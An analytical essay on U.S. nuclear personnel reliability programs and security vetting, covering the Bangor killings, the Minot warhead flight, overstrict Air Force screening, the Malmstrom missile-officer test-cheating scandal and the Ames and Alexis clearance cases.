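After the killings, the base commander and the chief of naval operations both ordered reviews of the program. GAO's auditors began their own review in November 1990 and visited four nuclear sites, including at least one from each service. They stopped after those visits because Pentagon officials said they were already rewriting the program's directive. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a letter to the defense secretary, therefore describes a small sample.

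The Pentagon's assistant for nuclear matters told GAO's auditors that reports from peers were "rarely a factor" in alerting supervisors to problems. This was his impression, and GAO did not count the reports itself. But he had no obvious reason to make the program look worse than it was, and the Bangor cases fit what he said. The directive then in force did not require members to report one another.

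GAO also found the criteria for certification vague. Commanders had to judge whether someone's past behavior made them unreliable, with little guidance on how serious or recent it had to be. Some had certified people with convictions for drunk driving. At one site, 6 of the 54 personnel files auditors read recorded drug use before military service. One of the six people had told interviewers about using marijuana 20 to 30 times in high school, about a decade earlier. The commander may have been right to overlook this, but the files contained no explanation, so a later reviewer could not check the reasoning. Another commander might have rejected a similar person.

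The services also differed on repeating background investigations. The Army reinvestigated military and civilian staff in critical positions every five years, while the Air Force reinvestigated only the military staff. The Navy had no such requirement for the program. It relied on continuous evaluation by colleagues and supervisors at each base, and at Bangor they had missed or ignored the signs.

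Five-yearly investigations would probably not have prevented the Bangor deaths, though. Drizpaul had been in the Navy for less than three years and Jelly was 18, so neither would have been due for one. A new check on Metcalf would probably have found nothing new, because the police still had not charged him over his girlfriend's death.

Some sites offered no formal training to the program's monitors, the staff who gather information for the commander from clinics, personnel offices and other sources. A contractor had identified most of these weaknesses in 1989. Abrams also wanted every candidate to have an examination by a doctor, standardized psychological tests and an interview about emotional stability. These might have helped with some candidates, but they would not have revealed problems that developed after certification. Abrams (1986), in *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling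 of Nuclear Weapons*, had already quoted two researchers who found that the Navy's most dangerous situations involved people who showed no sign of psychiatric trouble when first assigned.

### Why colleagues stay silent

Jelly's fellow Marines told investigators that they had not reported his talk of suicide because he was always "joking around". This is believable, since strange remarks are common among bored young men on guard, and someone who hears only one may have no reason to take it seriously. A supervisor who had heard about the noose, the needle and the badly loaded rifle together would have had much more reason for concern.

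Loyalty also matters, and the Navy's own report of August 1991 noted that service members were reluctant to inform on each other. If a sailor reports a friend who then stays on the crew, the two may have to spend months together on a submarine. The sailor also has to weigh the harm to the friend against a disaster that will probably never happen, and if reporting the friend does prevent one, nobody may ever know.

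Supervisors have their own reasons not to act. In the 1986 paper, Abrams notes that commanders avoided citing psychiatric illness as the reason for a transfer because of the stigma, and that strict enforcement could leave them without people they needed. The commander of one Army missile company ignored a subordinate's request for a drug detection program for three months, knowing he was unlikely to get certified replacements. He relented only after some of his soldiers were arrested. In an Army missile battalion, a couple who sold marijuana identified 125 users, including 23 members of the reliability program. All 23 stayed in the program because there was no hard evidence against them. Soldiers who saw such cases would have had good reason to doubt that reporting a colleague would achieve anything.

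This problem might be worse for an emulated official. If the official ran much faster than humans, only other emulations running at a similar speed could observe the official from day to day. If they were close colleagues or copies of the same person, they might be just as reluctant to report what they saw.

### The revised directive

The Department of Defense issued its new rules, *Nuclear Weapon Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)*, in May 1993. They required personnel to report colleagues' problems as well as their own, a requirement that still applies. They also listed suicide threats, impulsiveness and unusual moods as possible grounds for removal, so a Marine who knew the rules would have had less excuse for treating Jelly's behavior as a joke.

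The draft that GAO saw already contained the current warning that silence may cast doubt on a person's own reliability. The warning gives a sailor a reason to speak up early, but it could also discourage late reports, because a sailor who has kept quiet for six months would have to admit it. Two decades later, missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana still said nothing when they knew that colleagues were sharing test answers.

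The final text was weaker than the draft on some points. The draft would have limited marijuana use before joining to six times. The final text accepts "experimental or infrequent use" of cannabis and leaves the commander to decide what that means. GAO had reported that the draft would require formal training for the officials who run the program, but the 1993 directive says only that they "should" receive it.

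The rules on alcohol became much more specific. Commanders had to remove anyone diagnosed with alcohol dependence. The conditions for returning after a permanent removal were much like today's and included giving up alcohol. The draft also proposed reinvestigating everyone in the program every five years, which would have ended the differences between the services.

It is hard to tell whether the new duty made people more willing to report their colleagues. The directive kept the requirement for annual returns, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published yearly decertification figures for any period after 1990. GAO wrote in 1992 only that permanent removals had stayed below 4 percent a year for several years.

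## How the Air Force program outgrew its purpose

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber carried six cruise missiles with live nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Nobody involved knew the warheads were on board. Investigators blamed slack procedures and inattention, not an unstable or disloyal individual, so better personnel screening would probably not have prevented the flight. But the Air Force responded by tightening control over everything nuclear, including the Personnel Reliability Program. Outside experts later concluded that the program had become so strict that it was making nuclear work less safe.

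### The flight from Minot

The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the mistake to a late change of plan. The board is a committee of outside experts that advises the defense secretary. Larry Welch, a former Air Force chief of staff, led the investigation.

Minot was sending old cruise missiles to Barksdale after removing their warheads. A B-52 carries these missiles in two racks of six, one under each wing. Shortly before the flight, staff swapped one of the scheduled racks for another whose parts were closer to expiring. They updated the movement plan but not the crews' daily work sheets, so the crews collected the originally scheduled rack, which still had its warheads. The team that opened the storage building did not check the missiles properly. The towing crew, the aircraft's crew chief and the flight crew should each have checked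 them again, but none did. A crew at Barksdale finally followed the procedure and found the warheads.

These checks had been weakening for years, and some crews no longer thought that "verify" meant going to look. The first check was supposed to take about 45 minutes and be finished before anyone did anything else in the building, but crews had started hitching up the trailer during it. Minot staff had once marked missiles without warheads by putting placards on several sides of the rack and orange cones around it, but by 2007 they used a single sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring a signed record of serial numbers each time one crew handed a bomber's weapons to another.

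Each shortcut saved time and did no visible harm, so the crews had little reason to go back to the slower method. Inspectors could have stopped this but missed it. In one kind of readiness inspection, a bomber unit sometimes had to prepare only one aircraft. Welch told the Senate Armed Services Committee in February 2008 that the scope of inspections had become "too thin" to show whether units were ready, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*. An Air Force general replied that the service still trusted its inspection system, though it was considering giving units less warning. Time (2008) quoted Welch as telling the senators that people throughout the nuclear forces believed the country's leaders did not value their work.

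The Defense Science Board's *Independent Assessment of the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (2011) notes that the same advisory group had made similar criticisms of the reliability program in 2004, three years before the Minot flight. So the Air Force was already checking its people's records too zealously before the flight, while checking too little of their work with the weapons, and its response to Minot made the record checks even more excessive.

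### More inspectors, less time

In March 2008, officials discovered that the military had also shipped nuclear missile components to Taiwan by mistake. The Air Force's civilian head and its chief of staff later resigned. Several commanders had already lost their careers over the Minot flight, so those who remained had good reason to fear any further error.

By the time Welch's group returned to the nuclear bases in 2010, the extra scrutiny had done some good. The group judged the risk of another unauthorized transfer to be close to zero and found the crews professional and disciplined. In *Defense Science Board*, a commentary for the Federation of American Scientists, Kristensen pointed out that the group gave little detail on how much the units' proficiency had improved, and wished it had compared their inspection grades.

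The burden was easier to measure. In 2009, Minot had only 65 days, including weekends and holidays, without an inspection, a major exercise, an important visitor or some other special effort. In the first eight months of 2010, it had 25. Some units in Europe with fewer than 150 people received 80 or 90 inspectors at a time. At one of them, nine inspectors examined the reliability records that one staff member kept for 142 people. Nearly 48 percent of the senior sergeants who specialized in maintaining nuclear weapons worked at headquarters, where they wrote policy for the rest or inspected them.

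### From no reasonable doubt to no doubt

The reliability program's written standard was reasonable, requiring officials to ensure that there was "no reasonable doubt" about a person's reliability. Earlier rules had required reliability beyond any doubt, which the Defense Science Board called unattainable. But many units were still trying to meet the old standard. When the board asked commanders what the standard was, none of them quoted the current one.

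The board described how requirements built up without anyone deciding to add them. The guidance on medical conditions was vague, so some clinicians advising commanders assumed the worst. Inspectors also had to interpret it, and they recorded their interpretations in reports that passed from unit to unit. Suppose an inspector criticizes one clinic for failing to explain an old knee injury in a patient's file. Clinics at other bases read the report and start documenting old knee injuries to avoid the same criticism. A year later, an inspector may consider a clinic careless for not doing this because all the others do, although nobody with the authority to make rules has approved the requirement.

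Getting rid of such a rule was much harder. Inspectors looked for missing checks and had little reason to criticize unnecessary ones. A commander who dropped a pointless check would save some time, mostly other people's, but might fail an inspection, with serious consequences for the commander's career.

After a series of failures, including missile officers cheating on tests, the defense secretary ordered an outside review of the nuclear forces, led by Welch and a retired admiral, John Harvey. Their report to the Department of Defense (2014) found that the Pentagon had dropped most of the unnecessary demands from its rules, but the team met no commander who had told staff to stop following them. Most commanders acknowledged that they kept the extra checks to protect themselves from inspectors, and that the checks did not make them more confident in their people.

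The skipped checks and the useless ones therefore had a similar cause. Nuclear accidents are so rare that a crew can skip a necessary check for years without causing one, and a commander who orders a useless check can go just as long without learning that it prevents nothing. The crews at Minot responded instead to the daily pressure to finish the job quickly, and commanders after 2007 responded to the pressure to pass the next inspection.

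### Suspension for the possibility of a problem

The stricter standard affected people mainly through what the Air Force called "potentially disqualifying information". This could be almost anything that might bear on reliability, including an illness, a debt or a traffic ticket. In practice, even the possibility of such information was enough to take someone off nuclear duties until officials had ruled out a problem.

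Medical appointments were the most common example. If a military clinic sent a technician to a civilian dentist for a filling, the technician was automatically taken off nuclear duty and had to report to the base clinic afterward to be reinstated. The Pentagon required only that someone follow up after the treatment. The Defense Science Board's *Air Force Nuclear Enterprise Follow-on Review* (2013) found that returning to work could take three to five days, even when there had been no cause for concern.

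Reviewers also kept going back over people's pasts. Investigators for a first Top Secret clearance looked back ten years, but reliability reviewers sometimes asked experienced staff about events in high school. In one recertification, they went back to a football injury. Under the rules on drug abuse, a commander could in principle remove someone permanently for taking three over-the-counter pills when the recommended dose was two.

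Inspectors came to test the paperwork itself. At one base, they recorded a major finding because the red stickers marking people's status were 1.5 inches across instead of 2. According to the board, inspection teams largely ignored other evidence of reliability, such as how well people did their jobs.

By 2014, medical staff handled most of the information about people in the program, including their finances and family troubles, and commanders had come to rely on audits of medical records. One clinician who served four nuclear sites decided, without a written order, to have staff reread the entire record of every new arrival, including people already certified elsewhere. Nobody in the chain of command objected, although this could keep someone from working for six to eight weeks.

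The audits did not address what worried commanders most, which was stress over work, money or family. When Welch's group asked commanders and program staff in 2010 to compare the dangers, they were much more concerned about such stress than about someone taking a new medicine. The 2014 team got the same answer. A supervisor who talks to a technician every day may notice that the technician's marriage is failing, but the medical file may contain nothing about it.

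### Why false positives made the work less safe

When commanders suspend a technician over a dental filling, that is a false positive. Somebody else has to do the technician's work, so such mistakes affect more than the individual, and a nuclear force has reason to avoid them.

The Defense Science Board found that the typical unit had filled 90 percent of its posts or fewer, and that the program had often suspended another 10 percent of the unit's people. In a unit with 100 posts, 90 people and 10 suspensions, the remaining 80 must each do 25 percent more work. Guards and maintenance crews worked longer shifts and extra ones. The board noted that the Air Force was accepting the risk that exhausted people would make a serious mistake to avoid the risk that a dental visit would incapacitate someone.

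The working time lost to suspensions probably mattered much more than the paperwork. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Personnel Reliability Program Reworked* reported an internal Air Force estimate that the program covered 12,000 airmen in 2012 and took nearly 38,000 hours of administrative work at the bases. That is about three hours per person. If commanders had suspended 5 percent of those airmen at any one time, the Air Force would have lost the work of 600 people, or about 1.2 million hours a year.

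Units also lost people before they started work. At some units where a large share of posts required certification, 40 to 50 percent of the people the Air Force sent were rejected, and each rejection could leave a post empty for another 60 to 90 days. Personnel offices often chose people without checking whether they could qualify, so some of those rejected would have failed any sensible standard. Earlier screening would have helped with those cases, but only better standards could have prevented the rejection of people who were fit.

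The 2014 team found that commanders were suspending people for a sprained ankle or a broken finger, in case they injured themselves further at work. Commanders also suspended people for having an eye examination, because the optician might use drops that temporarily make the eyes sensitive to light. Keeping someone with blurred vision away from a warhead for an afternoon can be sensible, but a supervisor could do that without formally suspending them from a program meant to identify unreliable people.

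Some especially conscientious people avoided needed examinations and treatment because they did not want to leave their teams short. The reviewers had in mind conditions that posed no danger, but someone who doesn't see a doctor about a sore knee also misses a chance for the doctor to notice something more serious. Airline pilots may similarly hide an illness to keep flying. Excessive strictness can therefore increase false negatives as well as false positives.

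Other people used the rules to get out of work. Anyone who wanted to avoid guard duty or a missile shift could claim to be stressed, and a commander who was afraid to use personal judgment would suspend them. Some did this, known as "playing the card", during training so that the Air Force would never send them to a nuclear post. The program could lose healthy guards who didn't want the work while dedicated guards stayed on duty with untreated complaints.

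An emulated official running at 100 times human speed would experience a three-day suspension as 300 days. Operators could pause the official, who would then experience no delay, but any emulated colleagues running at the same speed would still have to cover the vacant post for 300 subjective days. Because a pause would seem harmless to the official, reviewers might order one even more readily than Air Force commanders ordered suspensions.

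### Whether stricter review was worth it

The argument for suspending people when in doubt is that a single unreliable person could do great harm. Even a tiny chance that a technician who works with nuclear weapons is impaired may seem to justify a few days off duty. The Energy Department reasons similarly when it resolves doubts against the employee. Some senior officers also told Welch's group that heavy inspection would be necessary until units had regained the habit of treating nuclear work as special. They could point to the Minot flight, where one more careful check by any of four crews would have kept the warheads on the ground.

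Welch and his colleagues agreed that the program was important and that nuclear work required very high standards, but they argued that extra checks create their own risks. The checks tire the remaining staff, take up supervisors' time, and encourage people to rely on records instead of judgment. The 2014 team wrote, "Micro-perfection generates macro-risk to the mission." They also argued that the program did not have to catch everything, since supervisors saw their people every day and nobody was allowed to handle a nuclear weapon alone.

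This answer is convincing for routine medical appointments. The Defense Science Board reported that potential problems seldom turned out to be real, though it gave no figures. If one in every 10,000 such suspensions revealed someone who was unfit, and each suspension lasted three days, the Air Force would lose 30,000 working days to find that one person, whom a supervisor might have noticed anyway. The Air Force would improve safety more by using those days to let tired guards sleep.

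The answer is weaker when there is a specific sign of trouble. The Marines who heard Patrick Jelly talk about suicide at Bangor had much better grounds for concern than a dental appointment would give, and a commander would have been right to suspend him on suspicion alone. The two-person rule would not have protected Jelly from himself. It also gives less protection when both people are exhausted, or when each assumes that the other has checked, as the successive crews at Minot may have done.

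Neither side had measured the risks it was comparing. The reviewers relied on visits, interviews and their own experience, and they did not show that overworked units made more errors than fully staffed ones. Their reports were also not independent, because Welch led the investigations of 2007, 2010, 2012 and 2014. But a separate team of Pentagon officials visited the nuclear bases in 2014 and interviewed people there. According to the Department of Defense's *Summary of DoD Internal Nuclear Enterprise Review*, that team found the way the services ran the program "unduly burdensome, overly technical, and excessively risk-averse". It also found that some earlier attempts to fix problems in the nuclear forces had made them worse.

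### What changed in 2015 and 2024

Earlier improvements to the rules had not solved the problem. By 2012, the Pentagon had told inspectors to stop expecting perfect records and to look back no more than five years. It had also limited recertification to the period since a person's last certification. Some inspectors and squadrons kept their old practices, and many of the most troublesome requirements came from local instructions that units had added. Over more than 15 years, Welch's group had seen each reform bring a brief improvement before the emphasis on medical records returned.

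The Department of Defense tried to stop these additions in its 2015 manual, whose text the Department of the Air Force reprints. The manual allows the services and their units to write procedures for carrying out the program but not to add requirements. It also makes commanders solely accountable, so they could no longer leave the decision to a clinic or an inspector. The Air Force also rewrote its own manual to remove the need for local additions and make the standards clearer.

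The 2015 manual also let each service write separate reliability rules for the guards of nuclear weapons. The 2014 team had recommended taking guards out of the program altogether, because commanders already had to judge whether guards were fit to carry a gun. The Air Force now covers its guards under a separate program called Arming and Use of Force. The change is mainly administrative, since the Air Force describes the two programs as functionally the same in their essential elements.

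In its 2024 revision of the rules, the Air Force banned local supplements and told commanders not to remove people solely to avoid risk. It also invited anyone who found the rules interfering with the mission to contact the headquarters office responsible for them. Commanders can now question a useless requirement, which they had no way to do when inspectors' comments were turning into rules. A central office at the Air Force's personnel center now handles administrative screening, which should help it spot unsuitable candidates before they move.

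Some of the old habits remain in the 2024 text. Clinics must give the central office all the health records they have for a candidate, including those from before the person joined. They must also report any relevant medical finding before the person next performs nuclear duties, to "eliminate the opportunity" for someone with such a finding to work. That makes sense for a sedating drug, but a cautious clinician could again apply it to a sprained ankle. The Air Force has also added many detailed instructions to the Pentagon's text, and a busy squadron may not notice much difference between a new procedure and a new requirement.

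The best evidence that the changes had some effect comes from early 2016, when the Air Force reconsidered its security staff and most of those it had earlier removed or turned down could now qualify. This suggests that the new standards excluded fewer people, but it does not show whether commanders became better at recognizing people who should be excluded.

The rules improved, but the Air Force does not appear to have published the figures that would show whether daily practice did too, such as the share of each unit under suspension on an average day, the reasons for those suspensions and how many of them uncovered a real problem. In 2024, nine years after the Pentagon had barred the services from adding requirements, the Air Force still thought it necessary to forbid local supplements and removals made only to avoid risk. It may have been guarding against a return of these practices, or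 some units may never have stopped them.

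## Missile officers who shared test answers

Air Force detectives working on a drug case searched the phones of missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and found answers to the officers' monthly proficiency tests. By March 2014, the Air Force had investigated 100 officers for sharing the answers or knowing about the sharing. That was about half the launch officers in the base's 341st Missile Wing, which kept 150 nuclear missiles ready to fire. All the officers investigated were certified as reliable under the Personnel Reliability Program.

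### From a drug case to 100 officers

The drug case began in the summer of 2013 with two young officers at Edwards Air Force Base in California. According to the Associated Press's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*, their phones held messages about illegal drugs to or from 11 officers at six other bases, including two officers at Malmstrom.

The Air Force announced on January 15, 2014, that it had implicated 34 officers in the cheating. According to Garamone's *34 ICBM launch officers implicated in cheating probe*, one officer had sent test answers to 16 others, and 17 more admitted knowing about it when officials questioned the rest of Malmstrom's crews. None of the 34 had reported it. The Air Force took them all off crew duty and suspended their security clearances.

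The count rose to 92 by the end of January and to 100 in March. Officials first thought the cheating took place in August and September 2013, but phone records showed it ran from November 2011 to November 2013. Meanwhile, the officers still on duty worked ten shifts a month instead of eight (Raatz, 2014, *Air Force, Global Strike Command taking aggressive action to address crew force*).

The Air Force published two sets of totals on March 27, because cases kept moving after its investigators had finished their report. U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014) contains most of the figures:

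| | Investigators' report | Count on March 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 9 | 9 |
| Found to have cheated or known | 79 | 82 |
| Still with the detectives | 10 | 9 |
| Total | 98 | 100 |

If the detectives handed one case to commanders and two new names came up, that would explain the difference. Most of the cases the detectives kept involved mishandling classified information.

More officers returned to work than the Air Force had expected. In March, officials estimated that 30 to 40 of the 82 could retrain and return to missile duty, according to the Flathead Beacon. Air Force Times' *15 air force officers to be discharged after cheating* (2014) reported that about two-thirds of the officers under investigation were back on alert by October. Even if that share includes the nine whom investigators cleared, it is well above the estimate. The Air Force had started discharge proceedings against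 15 others. In *A year later* (2015), Lowther, who had been one of the investigators, counted 16 officers who had lost pay and received a reprimand, while most of the rest got milder written sanctions.

### How a pass mark became a ranking

Launch officers took three written tests a month, each with about 30 questions, on subjects such as the handling of launch orders. They needed 90 percent to pass, but many believed that anything short of 100 percent would hurt their careers. In NPR's *To Stop Cheating, Nuclear Officers Ditch The Grades* (2014), one lieutenant said superiors had told him that a score of 90 made him "a D student".

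Commanders relied on the scores because they had little else to judge officers by. A crew spends 24 hours underground running checklists, and if all goes well, nothing happens that would distinguish a very good officer from an adequate one. *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto 2016), a master's thesis by an Air Force officer, makes this point in its summary of the official investigation. Senior leaders also wanted high averages to show that their units were ready for inspection. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said that in some cases scores had been the only difference between officers who were promoted and those who weren't.

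The tests were a poor way to rank officers. An officer with a 99 percent chance of answering any one question correctly would fail a test less than once a century, but would hand in about nine imperfect papers a year. A commander who compared such officers by their perfect scores would mostly be comparing luck and small slips. An officer who received the answers in advance could avoid those slips and look better than an equally capable colleague who had refused to cheat.

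### The "librarians" and the people who knew

Four junior officers, whom investigators called "the librarians", were at the center of the exchange (Burns, 2014, *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring*). They sent answers by text message, and one text included a photograph of a classified answer. All four hired lawyers early, so investigators could examine their messages but not interview them. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear forces, said that three of the four were also under investigation for drugs. He thought the cheating would probably never have happened without the four.

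The investigators' figures make that doubtful. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* reports that 67 of the 79 officers in their report had received answers, and 28 of those had also sent some. Another four had only sent answers, three had asked for them without success, and five had only known about the sharing. At most one of the 32 senders can have been a librarian, because the detectives had kept the other three librarians' cases. The librarians may have made the exchange faster and larger, but at least 31 other officers also sent answers.

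Some of that help was an old custom. NPR interviewed eight former launch officers, whose service spanned decades, for *Ex-Missile Crew Members Say Cheating Is Part Of The Culture* (2014), and seven admitted to some form of cheating. Often a senior officer looked over a junior's paper before it was handed in and pointed out answers to reconsider. Instructors at the training base in California had led some students to expect such help. Crews worked as teams underground, so an officer who corrected a partner's mistakes every day on duty may not have seen much wrong with doing the same in the classroom.

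Nobody reported the exchange for two years, although the reliability program required officers to. Many officers probably thought their superiors already knew. In the investigators' survey, 60.2 percent of respondents agreed to some extent that squadron leaders were aware of improper behavior, and 10.4 percent declined to answer. The investigators concluded that no commander had known about the specific methods used at Malmstrom, but officers who believed otherwise had little reason to report the exchange.

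By contrast, a single sailor exposed a similar scheme at a Navy reactor training site in South Carolina. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Systemic Problems* (2014), the sailor told superiors on February 3, 2014, that senior operators were sharing an examination. The Navy announced the case the next day and removed about 30 people. The news from Malmstrom was less than three weeks old, so the sailor had unusually good reason to expect superiors to listen.

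### Why neither the program nor the scores revealed it

The reliability program's commanders, medical staff and record checks did not uncover the cheating in two years, partly because the program screened for other problems. Drug tests and credit checks cannot detect text messages that share test answers. Only colleagues could have revealed the cheating, and most of those who knew about it were taking part.

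After the discovery, the Air Force used the program to look for cheating elsewhere. Wilson had every launch officer in the missile force asked, as part of their duties under the program, whether they knew of any shared test material. Nobody outside Malmstrom said yes. Wilson took this, along with interviews at the other bases, as a sign that the problem was limited to Malmstrom.

The answers from officers at the other bases are weak evidence, because an officer who answered yes risked losing a job and detectives weren't searching phones there. At Malmstrom, where the crews knew that detectives already had some of the messages, the same sort of question had produced 17 admissions. One of the former officers who told NPR about cheating had served at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming until 2013. But NPR's eight interviewees were not a representative sample, so the amount of cheating at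 the other bases remains unknown.

The cheating didn't show in the test scores either. Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke Test Scores Fell Flat During Alleged Cheating* reported that scores in the summer of 2013, when officials initially thought the cheating had taken place, were among the lowest of that year. The tests varied in difficulty, which may account for the dip. And since the cheating had started in 2011, there were no months without cheating in 2013 to use for comparison.

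In January 2014, the Air Force made the whole missile force take a new test within about two days. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* reported that 472 officers took it and 95.6 percent passed, close to the historical rate. Officials had suspended only the first 34 suspects by then, so many of the people they identified later probably took the test too, with little time to share answers. The result suggests that most officers knew enough to pass honestly. The pass rate would therefore look normal whether or not they cheated, and the perfect scores, which commanders cared about most, could have come from either knowledge or answers shared by phone.

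Emulated officials would have far more time to share answers. If two of them ran at 100 times human speed and reviewers gave them the same test an hour apart, the first would have about four subjective days to describe the questions to the second.

### Unfit officers or a bad test

The number of officers who cheated is the best evidence against the test. General Mark Welsh, the Air Force chief of staff, said that about 40 percent of each of the wing's three squadrons had taken part in the wrongdoing, according to Defense One (2014). If commanders had mistakenly certified a few dishonest people, the cheats would more likely have been few or clustered in one squadron. They also came from all three of the Air Force's routes to becoming an officer, and three-quarters were lieutenants, too junior to have started the custom. Lowther writes that none of them cheated in order to pass. The former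 officers told NPR that crews still performed correctly in a launch simulator every month while instructors watched.

But roughly half the launch officers at Malmstrom faced the same tests and pressure, and investigators did not implicate them. Some may have cheated without leaving evidence on a phone, and others may never have been offered help. Still, the pressure did not force anyone to cheat. Malmstrom's crews also reported less confidence than crews elsewhere in the fairness and integrity of testing at their base, though they answered the survey after the scandal broke, which may have affected their replies.

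The evidence that the officers were competent is also thin, since much of it comes from people who had cheated. In April 2013, the Air Force took 17 launch officers at Minot off duty after crews there received a poor but passing grade for missile operations, even though the officers had presumably been passing their written tests.

I think the bad test explains why so many ordinary officers joined in, but it doesn't excuse them all equally. Glancing at a partner's paper and texting friends a photo of a classified answer are both cheating, but the second also shows poor judgment about secrets, which the program is supposed to detect. So it was reasonable to remove the librarians. Replacing everyone else would probably have achieved little, because the new lieutenants would have taken the same tests and learned the same customs.

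### The repairs

The Air Force removed nine leaders at Malmstrom, including the commanders of all three missile squadrons, and the wing's commander resigned. None had cheated, but they lost their posts because they had not known what their crews were doing. Yet Wilson also blamed commanders across the missile force for supervising their people too closely. He distinguished between directing everyone's actions and knowing what goes on. The investigation gives some support for this distinction, since leaders had demanded high scores but stayed out of the classrooms because they thought they would be disruptive.

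The Air Force kept the 90 percent pass mark but stopped recording scores, so an officer who passed had nothing to gain from a perfect score. Within a year, it had replaced the monthly tests with an extra session in the simulator, where crews could make mistakes without losing their qualification. It also planned to evaluate officers every 17 months through written tests, a simulated emergency and observation at work.

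These changes removed much of the motive for sharing answers, but commanders still had to choose whom to promote. Lieutenant Colonel Barry Little, who headed training at F. E. Warren, told NPR that simulator performance and reputation among peers would now count for more. Cheating is harder in front of an instructor than on a written test, but crews could still rehearse a leaked scenario. An officer whose career depends on what peers think also has another reason not to report a friend.

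Little is known about whether the reforms worked. Lowther returned to the three missile bases after a year, interviewed more than 50 people and found "a stark contrast" with his first visit. But he had helped investigate the problem, and he did not measure cheating. GAO reported in 2021 that the Pentagon could not effectively measure the results of the 2014 reforms it examined, partly because its morale surveys were unreliable. That finding concerned the guards at nuclear bases, but nobody appears to have published a better measure for launch officers. No other cheating ring has become known since, but that is only mildly reassuring because the last one went unnoticed for two years.

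### The drug ring at F. E. Warren

Two years after the Malmstrom scandal, detectives uncovered a drug ring among airmen who guarded the missiles at F. E. Warren. *Air Force troops guarding nuclear missiles used LSD, records show* (Los Angeles Times, 2018) describes the case from court records. The airmen had bought, shared and used LSD and other drugs for months, at parties and in a state park. The Air Force disciplined 14 of them, and courts-martial convicted six of using or distributing LSD. Prosecutors did not accuse anyone of taking drugs on duty.

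Airman Nickolos Harris, whom prosecutors described as the leader, had set rules for the group, the first of which was "No social media at all." In March 2016, one member broke it by posting a Snapchat video of himself smoking marijuana, which gave detectives their lead. As at Malmstrom, the discovery came from a phone, not from reviewers or a worried colleague.

The military's standard drug tests could not have caught the LSD, because the Pentagon had dropped it from the tests in December 2006 after it rarely turned up. That was a sensible way to save money while few people used LSD, but it also made the drug a safer choice for anyone who knew what the laboratories tested for. It is unclear whether these airmen knew. Harris also admitted to using cocaine, ecstasy and marijuana, which the laboratories did test for, but occasional tests can miss those too.

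## Security clearances: from fixed intervals to continuous vetting

Most Americans who handle government secrets are outside the Personnel Reliability Program, so no commander has to certify them as reliable and no clinic forwards their medical findings. For decades, the main safeguard after they received a clearance was a new background investigation at fixed intervals. Between investigations, the government depended on clearance holders and their colleagues to report problems. Since 2018, it has been replacing these periodic investigations with automated checks of police, financial and travel records.

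### The old cycle

Investigators used to reinvestigate people with a Secret clearance every ten years and those with Top Secret every five, according to Vergun, in *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*. For a Top Secret reinvestigation, the employee filled in a long questionnaire about homes, jobs, foreign contacts, arrests, debts and drug use. Investigators then searched FBI and other federal files, obtained a credit report, checked with local police, and interviewed the employee and some people who knew the employee at work and at home. A Secret reinvestigation consisted mainly of record checks, with interviews only if something looked wrong. An adjudicator then weighed the evidence and either renewed the clearance or moved to revoke it.

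If a problem is equally likely to start at any point in the cycle, half an interval will pass on average before the next investigation begins, which is two and a half years for Top Secret and five for Secret. Even then, investigators will find the problem only if there is a record of it, someone witnessed it, or the employee admits it.

### Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who worked on Soviet operations, began selling secrets to the KGB in April 1985 and continued until the FBI arrested him in February 1994. In a report that November, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that his betrayal had cost the CIA almost all its agents in the Soviet Union, ten of whom the Soviets executed.

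During those nine years, Ames took polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, and the CIA reinvestigated his background in 1991. He kept his clearance each time, although by 1991 he had paid $540,000 in cash for a house and was driving a Jaguar to work on a salary of less than $70,000 a year.

In 1989, a colleague told the CIA's counterintelligence staff about Ames's spending. An investigator found Treasury records of three large cash transactions, but then left for a training course and other assignments, and the inquiry stalled. When officials looked into the money again, a source in Colombia suggested that Ames's wife's family was rich, which seemed to explain it. The examiners who gave Ames his second polygraph did not have the financial information.

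A shorter interval would probably not have helped much in the case of Aldrich Ames. The 1991 review came in the middle of his spying, when his wealth was already obvious, but different offices held different parts of the evidence. If the CIA had reinvestigated him every year in the same way, he might have passed each time.

The timing of a check also affected what it could find. Ames had money trouble after a divorce, and his first payment from the KGB was $50,000. A credit check in early 1985 might have shown that he was under financial pressure, but one a year later could have shown that he was paying his debts. He was eventually caught because a joint CIA and FBI team compared his bank deposits with his calendar and noticed, in 1992, that he had made large deposits shortly after meeting a Soviet diplomat.

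### Aaron Alexis

On September 16, 2013, Aaron Alexis, a computer contractor with a Secret clearance, killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. Inquiries by the Navy and the Defense Department found warning signs from both before and after he received his clearance.

Seattle police had arrested him in 2004 for shooting out the tires of a car. He did not disclose the arrest when he joined the Navy in 2007. Investigators learned of it from FBI records and asked him about it, but they wrote in their report only that he had deflated the tires, not that he had used a gun. The Navy granted the clearance in 2008.

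Police arrested him again in Georgia in 2008 for disorderly conduct and in Texas in 2010 for firing a gun in his apartment. His superiors in the Navy knew about these incidents but did not report them to the officials responsible for his clearance. His clearance was still valid when he left the Navy with an honorable discharge in 2011, and it helped him get work with a military contractor. His next reinvestigation was not due until 2017 at the earliest.

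The last warning came six weeks before the shooting, when Alexis, who was working in Rhode Island, told police that people were following him and using a microwave machine to send vibrations into his body. His employer, a company called The Experts, withdrew his access for two days, then restored it without telling the government. The Navy's investigators concluded that he would have lost his access if the company had reported what it knew.

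Automated checks might have alerted officials to the arrests in 2008 and 2010, years before a reinvestigation would have. Officials might still not have revoked his clearance, because Texas prosecutors did not charge him over the gunshot. The checks would probably have missed the episode in Rhode Island, because he called the police in fear and was not arrested. The Defense Department's independent reviewers recommended more continuous monitoring, but they also wanted fewer people to have clearances, which would have left officials with fewer people to watch.

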